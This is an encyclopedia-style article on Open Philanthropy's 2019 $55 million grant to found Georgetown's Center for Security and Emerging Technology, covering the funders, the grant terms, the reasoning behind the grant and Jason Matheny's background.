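# Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant founding Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

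## The 2019 grant and the parties to it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Its staff study what artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies mean for national and international security. In January 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a single grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown to set up the center. It published the terms and its reasons on a grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who until August 2018 had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research funder of the US intelligence community.

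### Open Philanthropy and its donors

Open Philanthropy researches causes, looks for organizations to support and advises donors on where to give. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm that would consider any kind of giving opportunity. Its partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became a separate organization on June 1, 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that the split was partly about reputation, because GiveWell was known for thorough and fairly uncontroversial work while Open Philanthropy took on causes that were much more open to debate. In November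 2025 the organization changed its name again, to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, though other donors have contributed at times, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page. Both also sat on the five-member board that oversaw Open Philanthropy when it became independent. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no full-time staff and relies on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell to tell it what to fund. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving wrote that for most of its history it had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures." So although several legal entities stood behind the CSET grant, in practice it came from one pair of donors advised by one team.

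Open Philanthropy is said to have "recommended" the grant because it generally does not pay grants itself. According to its guide to the grant process, a staff investigator first works out a proposal with the organization that would receive the money. This typically takes one to three months, though a large or complicated project can take six to nine months or longer. The investigator then writes up the case for senior leadership, and together they decide whether to go ahead. If they do, Open Philanthropy sends a formal recommendation to an outside funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose donors advise on how to spend it). The partner runs legal checks, gives its own approval and pays the grant.

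The partner could legally refuse a recommendation but almost never does. By Open Philanthropy's count, its partners have funded over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 formal recommendations it has made since it began, and most of the exceptions fell through because the grantee asked to cancel. Open Philanthropy therefore effectively made the decision on CSET, and Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior research analysts, investigated the grant. Good Ventures also lists the grant on its site, under *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, but neither organization names the fund that made the payment.

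People most often link Open Philanthropy with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources. The link is partly historical and partly one of method. The movement got its name in 2011, the year Moskovitz and Tuna started what became Good Ventures, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?* Open Philanthropy starts by comparing causes, whereas most foundations start from a cause the donor cares about. It compares them by how many people a problem affects and how badly (importance), how little money it already attracts (neglectedness) and how much additional money could achieve (tractability).

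Outsiders most associate effective altruism with global health, where donors can measure fairly well what their money achieves. AI became a cause through a different argument, that even a small chance of preventing a global catastrophe might be worth a great deal. Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016. Muehlhauser told the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, for the March 2019 article *Important But Neglected*, that AI had seemed very important and mostly neglected by funders, but that Open Philanthropy was much less certain it could make a difference. It accepted that uncertainty as part of what it calls hits-based giving, in which many grants may achieve little if a few achieve a great deal. The article also reported that Open Philanthropy considered itself an effective altruist organization based on its overall goals.

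### What a Washington think tank does

A think tank produces research and advice for policymakers. Its staff write reports, brief officials and legislators, testify before Congress and talk to the press, and many move in and out of government jobs. The Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program at the University of Pennsylvania ranked think tanks worldwide, and its *Global Go To Think Tank Index Reports* describe them as a bridge between the academic and policymaking communities.

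Histories of Washington think tanks usually start with the Brookings Institution, founded in 1916 as the Institute for Government Research. Troy (2011), in *Devaluing the Think Tank*, says the old description of think tanks as "universities without students" fit reasonably well from the early 20th century until well after the Second World War, when these centers modeled themselves on academic institutions and worked on technical questions of policy. *Academic Pursuits and Involvement in Decision-Making*, a 2023 journal article on American university think tanks, quotes an older definition that requires a think tank to be permanent, which excludes commissions with a temporary assignment. Permanence matters to anyone paying to start a think tank, because they must commit to salaries and offices well before there is any work to judge. Open Philanthropy said its grant was large partly because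 a new center needs a long commitment.

A free-standing think tank such as Brookings has its own board, hires its own staff and raises money under its own name. A center inside a university works under the university's name and rules. It can draw on faculty and students, and the university is the legal recipient of its grants. According to On Think Tanks' *Universities and think tanks*, the university's standing makes it easier for a center to be heard, but university administration is slow to adapt, and academic research often takes years when officials want an answer within a month.

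CSET relies on organizations outside Georgetown for its funding, according to The Hoya, the university's student newspaper. This makes the center hard to classify. It belongs in TTCSP's category for policy research centers at universities. But TTCSP also has a "quasi independent" category, for bodies that are autonomous from government but get most of their money from a donor or interest group that has significant influence over how they operate. CSET calls Open Philanthropy its main funder, so it meets the funding condition. One dispute about the grant is whether Open Philanthropy also has significant influence over how CSET operates.

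### The terms

Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University the $55 million in January 2019, an average of $11 million a year over five years. The grant became public on February 28, 2019, when Georgetown announced the center and Muehlhauser (2019) published a two-paragraph notice, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, on Open Philanthropy's blog. The Washington Post published *Georgetown Launches Think Tank on Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) the same day. In its announcement, Georgetown called CSET the largest center in the United States focused on AI and policy, and placed it in the Walsh School of Foreign Service, the university's school of international affairs.

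The grant page is the fullest public account of what the money was for. CSET's staff reviewed it before publication, so it is best read as a description that both sides could live with. It contains three goals:

- to assess global developments in key technology areas, especially in countries of interest to US policymakers
- to write reports and give briefings for policymakers, with practical options
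- to train staff, students, faculty and affiliates for important policy roles

None of these commits the center to a particular law or regulation or mentions accidents or catastrophes, although Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI." They describe a capacity, in the form of people who know the technology, write for officials and may later become officials themselves. A funder can check fairly easily whether such a capacity exists, but establishing whether it has made AI safer is much harder.

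Matheny described three planned streams of work in an interview with Georgetown University, *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. The first would compare countries' strength in AI by tracking investment, publications, data and hardware. The second would cover talent and know-how, including trade and workforce policy and the protection of information from theft. The third would study how AI interacts with other strategic technologies, such as cyber operations, and how competing nations might avoid accidents and miscalculation. The goals on the grant page do not mention accidents. They also omit an aim that appears in the university's timeline of the School of Foreign Service, which is to support academic work in security and technology studies.

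The founding team came largely from government and security research. Two members later ran the center. Dewey Murdick, its first director of data science, had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, and Helen Toner, its first director of strategy and plans, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

CSET's remit covered emerging technologies, a term Matheny used for fields such as AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, but for the first two years the center would work on AI and advanced computing. Matheny gave two reasons in the interview. AI would have broad effects on security, and over the previous four years policymakers' demand for analysis of it had grown much faster than think tanks could supply. He wanted to catch up with that demand before expanding to other subjects. Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy much the same about demand in Washington. Neither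 of them quantified the shortage, and both had an interest in its being real, though Matheny was a former official who had often made decisions about technology with less analysis than he wanted. The choice also suited the funder, whose own program was about AI.

### How large the grant was

By Inside Philanthropy's count in March 2019, Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to work on AI risk. Up to half of that was the $55 million for CSET, Open Philanthropy's largest grant on the subject. Its largest area, global health and development, had received more than $327 million, about three times as much as AI.

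These totals count the whole award, although Georgetown was to use it over five years. The annual figures are less lopsided, and Open Philanthropy pointed out that even with this grant it gave less each year to AI than to either global health or scientific research. The grant was still large compared with other donors' giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy had counted about $583 million in AI-related donations since 2015, from all sources and for all purposes, and the CSET grant equaled a little under a tenth of that. Inside Philanthropy wrote that the grant might make Open Philanthropy the largest funder of AI oversight.

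### Chronology, 2018 to 2026

- August 2018: Matheny steps down from IARPA at the end of a three-year term, according to Nextgov's *IARPA Gets a New Director* (2018).
- January 2019: Open Philanthropy awards Georgetown $55 million over five years.
- February 28, 2019: Georgetown announces the grant and the center.
- January 2021: Open Philanthropy recommends a further $8 million in general support, money for the center as a whole and not for a named project.
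- March 2021: Matheny takes up White House posts on technology and national security, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021).
- Spring 2021: Murdick serves as interim director, CSET reports, and later that year as director.
- August 2021: Open Philanthropy recommends $38.92 million over three years, again as general support.
- June 2022: Matheny's White House service ends, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).
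- 2024: Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, writes to federal agencies about donor-funded AI experts in government and names Moskovitz.
- September 2, 2025: Toner succeeds Murdick, as interim executive director, CSET (2025) announces.
- November 18, 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- April 17, 2026: The Washington Examiner reports on documents showing that Matheny brought a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, into the White House.
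- 2026: Toner is executive director, no longer interim, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* profile.

Open Philanthropy holds that well-advised policymakers are among the best protections against the dangers of advanced AI, and that Matheny's team was unusually well placed to advise them. Matheny and Georgetown argue that a center close to the Capitol could help close the gap between technologists and policymakers. Critics, including Cruz, object that wealthy donors gain influence over public policy when they pay for the experts who go on to shape it. The disagreements are over whether a new center was the right approach, how independent it can be of the funder that supplies most of its money, and whether the reasoning behind the grant still held after Matheny left. Open Philanthropy had stated in writing that it would need to reconsider its support if he did.

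## Open Philanthropy's case for paying for advice to Washington

On the grant page, Open Philanthropy began its case for CSET by ranking AI research among the few scientific fields that were moving fastest, were hardest to predict and might change the world most. It expected the results to be good for society on the whole, but saw risks from deliberate misuse and unintended consequences.

Muehlhauser was more exact about the scale in a 2020 Open Philanthropy blog post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The concern was transformative AI, meaning software that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This does not require machines that match human intelligence. He gave the example of a few narrow systems that the United States and Russia might use to automate key parts of nuclear command and control. Those systems would qualify if they became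 the main cause of an unintended nuclear war, though he hoped this was very unlikely. He also stated a motive that does not appear on the grant page. Open Philanthropy's AI program was part of its giving based on longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-run future is a moral priority.

Open Philanthropy expected calls for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept advancing quickly. It thought a large funding decision or a new regulation could greatly change both the benefits and the risks of AI. The outcome would depend on "details that are difficult to foresee today."

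Much of the argument rests on Open Philanthropy's view that the details of policy mattered a great deal and that nobody could yet specify them. A funder who knew the right regulation could pay people to campaign for it, and if the details made little difference, it would hardly matter who advised the government. On Open Philanthropy's view, it makes sense to pay for people who understand the technology and whom officials trust, so that they are in place when the decisions come. Building such a group takes years, which is a reason to start early.

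As Inside Philanthropy summarized the reasoning, a private donor should pay because companies have a profit motive to push the technology forward and governments have little incentive to look past the next election. Congress had already given AI some attention, creating a National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Open Philanthropy claimed only that a funder outside academia, industry and government might be well placed to reduce the risks.

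Open Philanthropy concluded that good long-run advice to policymakers was one of the most promising ways to improve how advanced AI turns out, and that this grant was the best chance it could expect for some time to fund such advice. The first conclusion is easier to accept than the second, because someone can agree that officials need good advice and still doubt that a given team will supply it or that officials will take it. Open Philanthropy's evidence was the team's record and conversations about Matheny with leaders in defense, intelligence and policy. It kept the conversations confidential because they were in effect reference checks, so outsiders can't check its reading of them.

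### Danzig's diagnosis

Open Philanthropy also thought that people in national security and foreign policy often concentrate too much on having better technology than their rivals. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, shared this view. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his report *Technology Roulette* in May 2018.

Danzig accepts that the US military has good reasons to pursue technological superiority, among them that a stronger military deters attack. But deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, and Danzig expects the United States to lose control of some of the new military technologies it builds, because they are complex and opaque and interact with one another. Superiority can add to the danger, because other countries soon acquire what one country invents, and they are likely to have lower safety standards and less money for safety.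 In a passage that Inside Philanthropy quoted, he compares this to loading more and more bullets into more and more revolvers "held to the head of humanity."

Military officials often answer that a person will always make the final decision to use force. Danzig thinks this offers little protection and will offer less over time. As the news site Breaking Defense explained in *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), pilots and commanders already see most of a battle through screens, so a person who approves a strike relies on information from the machines they are supposed to check.

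Danzig calls some of the dangers emergent effects, properties of a whole system that nobody could find in any one of its parts. His example is the start of the First World War. Breaking Defense recounts that by 1914 the great powers had railroads, telegraphs, quick-firing artillery and bureaucracies for mass mobilization, but nobody had used them together on such a scale. An army that deployed quickly could strike before the other side was ready, so each government had a reason to move first. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no, because Germany's plans were so intricate that changing them would have thrown the army into chaos.

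Faster trains for one country would not have removed this danger, and might have made its neighbors more anxious to move first. Something similar could happen with cyber weapons. Each one exploits a particular flaw in an enemy's software and becomes useless once the enemy repairs that flaw, so the attacker is under pressure to use it before then. Open Philanthropy listed "use it or lose it" first strikes, along with arms races, among the emergent effects that advanced AI might bring.

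Gavin (2017), in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, a chapter on the railroad analogy, warned that too many other things differ to allow meaningful comparisons between technologies a century apart. He noted that historians would be glad just to be able to explain how railroads influenced decisions in the July 1914 crisis itself. The 1914 example illustrates what an emergent effect is, but it gives little idea of how likely one is with AI.

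*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) accepts that militaries around the world were adopting AI, but argues that they were spending far too little on it to count as an arms race. Open Philanthropy had written about what advanced AI could bring, so spending in 2021 does not refute its argument, but it does suggest that the danger of an arms race, too, was still a forecast when Open Philanthropy made the grant. Danzig himself wrote that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes.

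Danzig's remedies depend on officials. He wants the military to shift some effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents, and to design systems with failure and recovery in mind. He also wants the United States to work with its opponents on reporting systems, contingency plans, norms and treaties. No private funder can do these things directly, but if Danzig is right, changing how officials think about technology is worth paying for, and a think tank is one way to do it.

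The report offers less independent support for the CSET grant than it might appear to, because Open Philanthropy helped pay for it. In August 2017 it recommended $260,000 to CNAS so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. It wrote in *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security* that it broadly agreed with his concerns. Helen Toner, later on CSET's founding team, investigated that grant. In September 2018 Open Philanthropy added $400,352 to spread the ideas further, and wrote in *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* that the earlier money had allowed Danzig to produce the report. In a footnote on the CSET page, it disclosed only that it had funded outreach about the report. Because Danzig had a draft before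 the first grant, Open Philanthropy did not pay him to form his opinion, but when it funded the report it already held the view for which it later cited him.

Matheny was part of the same discussion. Danzig's report reproduces a checklist that Matheny used at IARPA before starting a research program. Its questions include how long a rival nation would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the developers would regret having created it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the program. The checklist is some evidence for Open Philanthropy's belief that Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. An IARPA program manager and a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke at the report's launch, which CNAS held in June 2018, so at least some senior people in Washington were already willing to discuss accidents.

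### Hits-based giving

None of this made success likely, but Open Philanthropy did not require that. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Hits-based giving* that the organization would support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Karnofsky's example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is as good as a grant of the same size with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, because a tenth of 5,000 is 500.

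Karnofsky compared this with venture capital and thought the approach suited philanthropists, who do not have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution in crop yields. He also preferred to back strong leaders with few conditions rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out a funder's own plan. A large grant to a center led by Matheny fits that preference.

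Hits-based giving is hard to test because when a funder expects most of its grants to fail, any one failure is weak evidence about its judgment. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study of how often the approach succeeds and offered $1,500 to get it done. On the CSET page, Open Philanthropy called the grant "an excellent bet" but gave no odds or estimate of the payoff, so readers can follow its reasoning but cannot calculate whether the expected payoff justified the grant.

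### Sign uncertainty

In Karnofsky's example, the worst outcome is that the money achieves nothing. Some grants can also do harm, and Muehlhauser's 2020 post for Open Philanthropy explains why this matters so much in AI policy. Even if a goal is achievable, a funder often does not know whether achieving it would be good or bad for society. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" because the effect could be positive or negative. He illustrated it with two hypothetical grants of $1 million each.

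| | Grant that either helps or does nothing | Grant that might also do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of almost no effect | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of +100 units of benefit | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of -100 units | 0% | 20% |
| Expected value | 40 units | 20 units |
| Cost per expected unit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The grant that might do harm has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 minus 0.2 × 100, or 20. That is half the value of the harmless grant, even though both have the same chance of a large success and the riskier grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm. If the possible harm were 200 units instead of 100, the riskier grant would have an expected value of zero. Hits-based giving can therefore include many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire. Muehlhauser added that sign uncertainty often pushes a goal's expected benefit per dollar below Open Philanthropy's threshold,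 although the organization had not settled what that threshold should be for grants about the long-term future.

A funder who pays for a campaign on AI regulation or the pace of AI development is betting on one answer to an uncertain question. Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. He was equally unsure about speeding up AI development in general. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a zero-sum contest, but people would have less time to work out safeguards.

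Paying for advice commits the funder to much less. Advisers can change their recommendations when the evidence changes more easily than an organization that exists to pass a particular law. Training is similarly flexible, because people keep what they have learned when the policy questions change. Muehlhauser wrote that, because of sign uncertainty, Open Philanthropy tended to fund work such as advice and training for governments and companies, and he gave CSET as an example. He wrote this almost two years after the grant, but Open Philanthropy described the same worry more simply on the grant page, as a fear that CSET might bring about regulation too soon.

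Advice can still do harm. CSET planned to compare countries' strength in AI. An accurate comparison might calm exaggerated fears of China, or it might persuade officials that they had to race, and CSET could not control how they reacted. Open Philanthropy was also betting on a policy direction, though a less specific one than if it had backed a particular law. It expected the team to give "safety-conscious" advice and hoped that policymakers would come to worry more about accidents.

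The large effects that Open Philanthropy hoped for make the problem more serious. Muehlhauser's post cites Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), which argues that the reasons effective altruists give for expecting a few projects to do enormous good can also be reasons to expect a few to do enormous harm. By this reasoning, if CSET has enough influence over American policy to justify $55 million, it can also do serious damage by giving bad advice.

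It was also unclear how much the best-informed advisers could know. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus on which ones would do more good than harm. But he named CSET's work on semiconductor supply chains among the research he had found especially informative. This is a funder's opinion of its own grantee, but it is some evidence that a center like CSET can help identify the right goals.

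Paying for advice is therefore a way to lower the chance of harm, and it is reasonable to prefer it to a particular regulation. This reasoning holds only if the advisers correct more mistakes than they introduce, so the choice of advisers matters a great deal.

### The Nunn-Lugar precedent

Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with a case from the end of the Cold War to show how much policy advice can achieve. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of fissile material. More than a million of its citizens worked at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger that terrorists or hostile states would get weapons and materials. Ash Carter and others wrote the resulting report and presented it to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, at a meeting arranged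 by Carnegie's president.

Nunn later said the report had "an astounding effect" and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators in about three or four weeks. Carter helped draft the bill. The resulting program provided hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific expertise to help former Soviet states dismantle weapons and secure nuclear materials. By 2013 it had eliminated 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental ballistic missiles. This is close to ideal for a funder looking for hits, because foundations paid for a piece of research and Congress then spent far more acting on it.

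Muehlhauser used the comparison only to show that policy on a dangerous technology can have a very large effect. He did not claim that the risks of AI resemble those of loose nuclear weapons, or that strict arms control for AI was urgent. He also accepted that Open Philanthropy might never fund AI policy work with as much impact.

Even within those limits, the case is less favorable to the CSET grant than it first seems. According to an account by Carter and William Perry that Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The report may have strengthened or hastened a plan the senators would have pursued anyway. The danger was also visible and the remedy fairly clear, since almost nobody saw a possible benefit in unguarded warheads. AI policy in 2019 had no danger as visible or remedy as clear. The foundations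 also paid for a task force to study a particular problem. Their success is a good argument for funding research that reaches lawmakers at the right moment, but it does not show that a funder needs to start a permanent center to do so.

### The risks Open Philanthropy stated

Open Philanthropy listed four reservations on the grant page:

- The grant might be premature. Useful advice on emerging technology is hard to give, and the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood.
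- By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might bring on regulation or other heavy government involvement too early, which could do harm.
- The case for the grant depended substantially on Matheny's leadership.
- Any new organization faces serious challenges, many of which nobody can anticipate.

Premature advice and the ordinary troubles of a new organization would mostly waste money, which hits-based giving allows for. Early regulation is a different kind of risk because it belongs in the bottom half of Muehlhauser's calculation, where a grant leaves the world worse off. Open Philanthropy answered that CSET shared its caution and was well placed to communicate carefully. The page describes no safeguard beyond this judgment about the staff. It also sets no date or test for deciding whether the grant was working, although one of its headings mentions "plans for follow-up."

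The fear of early regulation is in some tension with the rest of the case. Open Philanthropy wanted a center that officials would listen to, and the more they listened, the more attention AI would get. It could not have that influence without some risk of early regulation, but it could choose people it trusted to be careful.

Matheny's views therefore mattered to Open Philanthropy as well as his ability as a manager. If he left, both its support for CSET and what it called its "alignment" with the center's future plans would be in doubt. A weaker director might have made the center less effective, but one with different views could have turned an effective center toward policies that Open Philanthropy thought harmful. Open Philanthropy had made a five-year commitment to an institution that could outlast any one director.

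## Matheny's move from IARPA and the choice of Georgetown

Jason Matheny came to national security from public health. In a talk on careers in government, Matheny (2017) told an effective altruism audience that he had meant to become an architect until he came across the World Bank's *World Development Report* for 1993. The report compared health programs by how much healthy life they produced per dollar. Some could save a life for less than about $1,000, and the best were far more cost-effective than the worst. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy later based their work on similar comparisons. Matheny gave up architecture and spent several years working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mainly in South Asia.

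He changed course again in 2002, when scientists assembled a poliovirus from scratch. He was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard the news, according to *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile published by RAND, the research organization he has led since that year. He feared that someone would use the technique to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza, or to make something worse. Polio did not worry him much, because vaccines for it already existed. He began working on defenses against engineered diseases and wrote, without an introduction, to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range security problems. Marshall agreed to meet him in Washington, and Matheny got to know the national security world after that.

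In the same decade he co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research into growing meat from animal cells. He also worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, whose researchers studied threats to human survival. Matheny (2007) argued in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* that although events that could end humanity may be very unlikely, preventing them could have a high expected value because it would protect all future human lives. As an example, he calculated the cost-effectiveness of preventing large asteroid impacts. Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković (2008) discussed the subject in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

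Hits-based giving uses the same arithmetic, which Matheny had applied to extinction nine years before Karnofsky's post. He still held the idea in 2022, when he told RAND that he hoped history would remember him for reducing the risk of human extinction by 0.00000001 percent or more. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-billion reduction would save less than one life in expectation, so the ambition makes sense only if future generations count too.

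Matheny joined IARPA in 2009. He explained in the 2017 talk that he did not think he was especially good at research on catastrophic risk, and that he could do more by steering government money to people who were. One IARPA program manager had more than $50 million to develop ways of telling whether a DNA sequence is dangerous before a machine synthesizes it. Matheny recommended government jobs to his audience on similar grounds, saying that a 10% chance of influencing a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation. He also mentioned think tanks as a way to influence government from outside.

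At IARPA, Matheny oversaw a forecasting experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people predicted world events, and he ran a division called the Office for Anticipating Surprise. In August 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that he would become IARPA's director immediately (ODNI, 2015).

As director, Matheny changed how IARPA chose its research. The agency reviewed each proposal against a standard list of questions about its novelty, cost and risks. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), an interview about his time there, Matheny said the list left out what a rival might do with the result. He thought it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that someone would steal even a highly classified technology. He added questions about these risks, some of which Danzig reproduced. They also covered whether researchers could develop defenses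 before or alongside a weapon, and who should play the enemy and try to defeat it. Matheny gave no example of a program that IARPA dropped because of the answers, but he at least made people at the agency consider how a successful project might backfire.

He also co-led the plan for AI research that the White House released in 2016 and sat on its Select Committee on AI, created in 2018, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He was a commissioner of the National Security Commission on AI as well. His degrees were in art history, business, public health and applied economics, so he knew AI mainly from funding it and making policy on it.

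### Leaving IARPA

On August 14, 2018, Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats named Stacey Dixon to succeed Matheny. In the announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Stacey Dixon to be next director of IARPA*, Coats's office wrote that Matheny was leaving at the end of a designated term after three years in charge. He had become director in August 2015. The Cipher Brief's *Seeking the Security Flaws in Booming Technologies* dates Dixon's start to September, so the handover may have taken a few weeks.

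Fixed terms are normal at research agencies like IARPA. Program managers seldom stay more than five years, and Matheny had been there for about nine, in various jobs. He had also advised his 2017 audience to keep moving between government, industry, universities and nonprofits, so that each could learn from the others. The official explanation is therefore plausible, but the public record doesn't show whether he could have stayed longer or whether he already had a think tank in mind.

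In a July 2019 interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), Toner said she had spent the previous six to nine months setting up CSET, so her work began between about October 2018 and January 2019. The interview was for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization close to effective altruism. Wiblin disclosed that CSET's biggest donor also funded 80,000 Hours.

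### Why Matheny was a rare candidate

Open Philanthropy wanted a director who worried about catastrophic risk and whom security officials would trust. Few people met both conditions. A researcher at an institute like the one in Oxford could study human extinction for years without getting a security clearance or learning how an agency makes decisions. Matheny had been a program manager at IARPA, a job that requires a top-secret clearance, and later ran the agency.

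Even the more common combination of technical knowledge and policy experience was hard to find. Matheny said in 2017 that the government had great difficulty recruiting for jobs that required both. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that Washington lacked people who understood machine learning in detail and could also talk to an undersecretary of defense in terms the official used.

Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny combined the qualities it wanted "to a unique degree." It cited New Harvest, his years in global health and his contribution to a World Bank volume on disease control as signs that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible cost-effectively. It also had the evidence of his talk *Government driven science and technology*, which he gave at an effective altruism conference in 2016 while he was running IARPA.

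"Unique" is probably too strong, because Danzig had held a higher office and worried about the same kinds of accidents. But Matheny had also spent years thinking about how to compare good causes, and he had just finished running a research agency.

Open Philanthropy could judge Matheny's values from what he had published and said in public. His standing among security officials was harder to assess, partly because some of IARPA's most important successes were classified. Policy careers are also hard to evaluate from outside. Matheny told Statecraft that it can take years to learn whether a policy worked and that it's hard to isolate one person's contribution to a group effort, so people advance largely because others trust them. An outside funder therefore has to ask insiders whom they trust.

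Open Philanthropy held its confidential reference checks "on background," which usually means that the listener may use what people say without naming them. People tend to speak more frankly about a former colleague in confidence, and serving officials may have had further reasons to keep their names off a donor's website. Open Philanthropy reported that Matheny's reputation was good, but did not say how many people it had asked or whether any of them had doubts.

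Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reached the same conclusion. Its recommendation, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, gives Matheny's abilities as the main reason to trust the center. This adds little independent support, because Founders Pledge relied on research by Open Philanthropy's staff and had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy, which it disclosed.

### The shortage of analysis

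Matheny's argument for the center came from his experience as an official. He had to decide which technologies the United States should develop, which it should expect from other countries, and which called for countermeasures. In his interview with Georgetown University, he said he usually had less data and analysis than he wanted, often because there was too little time, and sometimes because he had no access to people with the right expertise or because technologists and analysts were not working closely enough together.

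A think tank could help with all of this by doing the research before an official needed it and by putting technical and policy people on the same project. Matheny thought the shortage was especially serious for AI.

Toner said that officials deal with so many subjects that when a technical one comes up, they can't learn it quickly or easily tell good analysis from an oversimplified cliché. She wanted to correct the idea that AI was like a rocket or an aircraft, a single invention that the United States could keep within its borders. At the time, researchers published almost all of their AI advances online. She sometimes replaced "AI" with "advanced statistics" in a sentence to see whether the sentence still made sense, a trick she thought she had learned from the law professor Ryan Calo.

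She also had some evidence of demand. In 2019 she testified before a commission that Congress had set up to examine the risks of American engagement with China. The commissioners sent some of their questions in advance, and she found the answers in draft reports her colleagues were already writing. Some overlap was likely because CSET chose many of its topics by asking policymakers what they wanted to know, but the commissioners were still asking for the kind of work the new center was doing.

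Officials may want analysis and still not use it. Matheny knew this from IARPA, where he had helped build a system that let intelligence analysts pool their forecasts. Thousands of analysts used it over about ten years, and the forecasting tournaments had shown that pooled judgments were more accurate. But he told Statecraft that, as far as he knew, American intelligence no longer had anything like it. Managers had little reason to keep it going, and he suspected that leaders are uncomfortable having their judgments graded.

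After working at the White House, Matheny also said its national security staff had too little time and sleep to read much. More reports would not have solved either problem, but CSET did plan to answer some agencies' questions quickly, which would at least have helped people who were short of time.

Matheny was fairly restrained when he described the dangers of AI to Georgetown. He said people should worry less about how powerful the systems were than about how easily they failed, since someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most of them. He did not mention extinction, though his published work shows that he cared about the larger risks too. Fragile systems were a more immediate problem for a defense official in 2019, and a new center had good reason to begin with risks its audience already recognized.

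### The reasons for Georgetown

Toner attributed CSET's start to demand in Washington, Matheny's availability to lead it, and Georgetown's willingness to host it. She did not include the $55 million, although Wiblin had mentioned it when he introduced her. She may have taken it for granted, but few new research groups could have grown to about 30 people in their first months without that much money.

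Matheny explained the choice of university in the interview that Georgetown published, so he may have been somewhat polite. He said the School of Foreign Service had particularly impressed the founders. He singled out its programs in security studies and in science, technology and international affairs, which he said had some of the country's leading security thinkers. The school could also provide staff. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's first fellows, already taught there, and Toner was about to start a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. CSET planned to hire graduate students as research fellows and to have undergraduates analyze data and review the literature.

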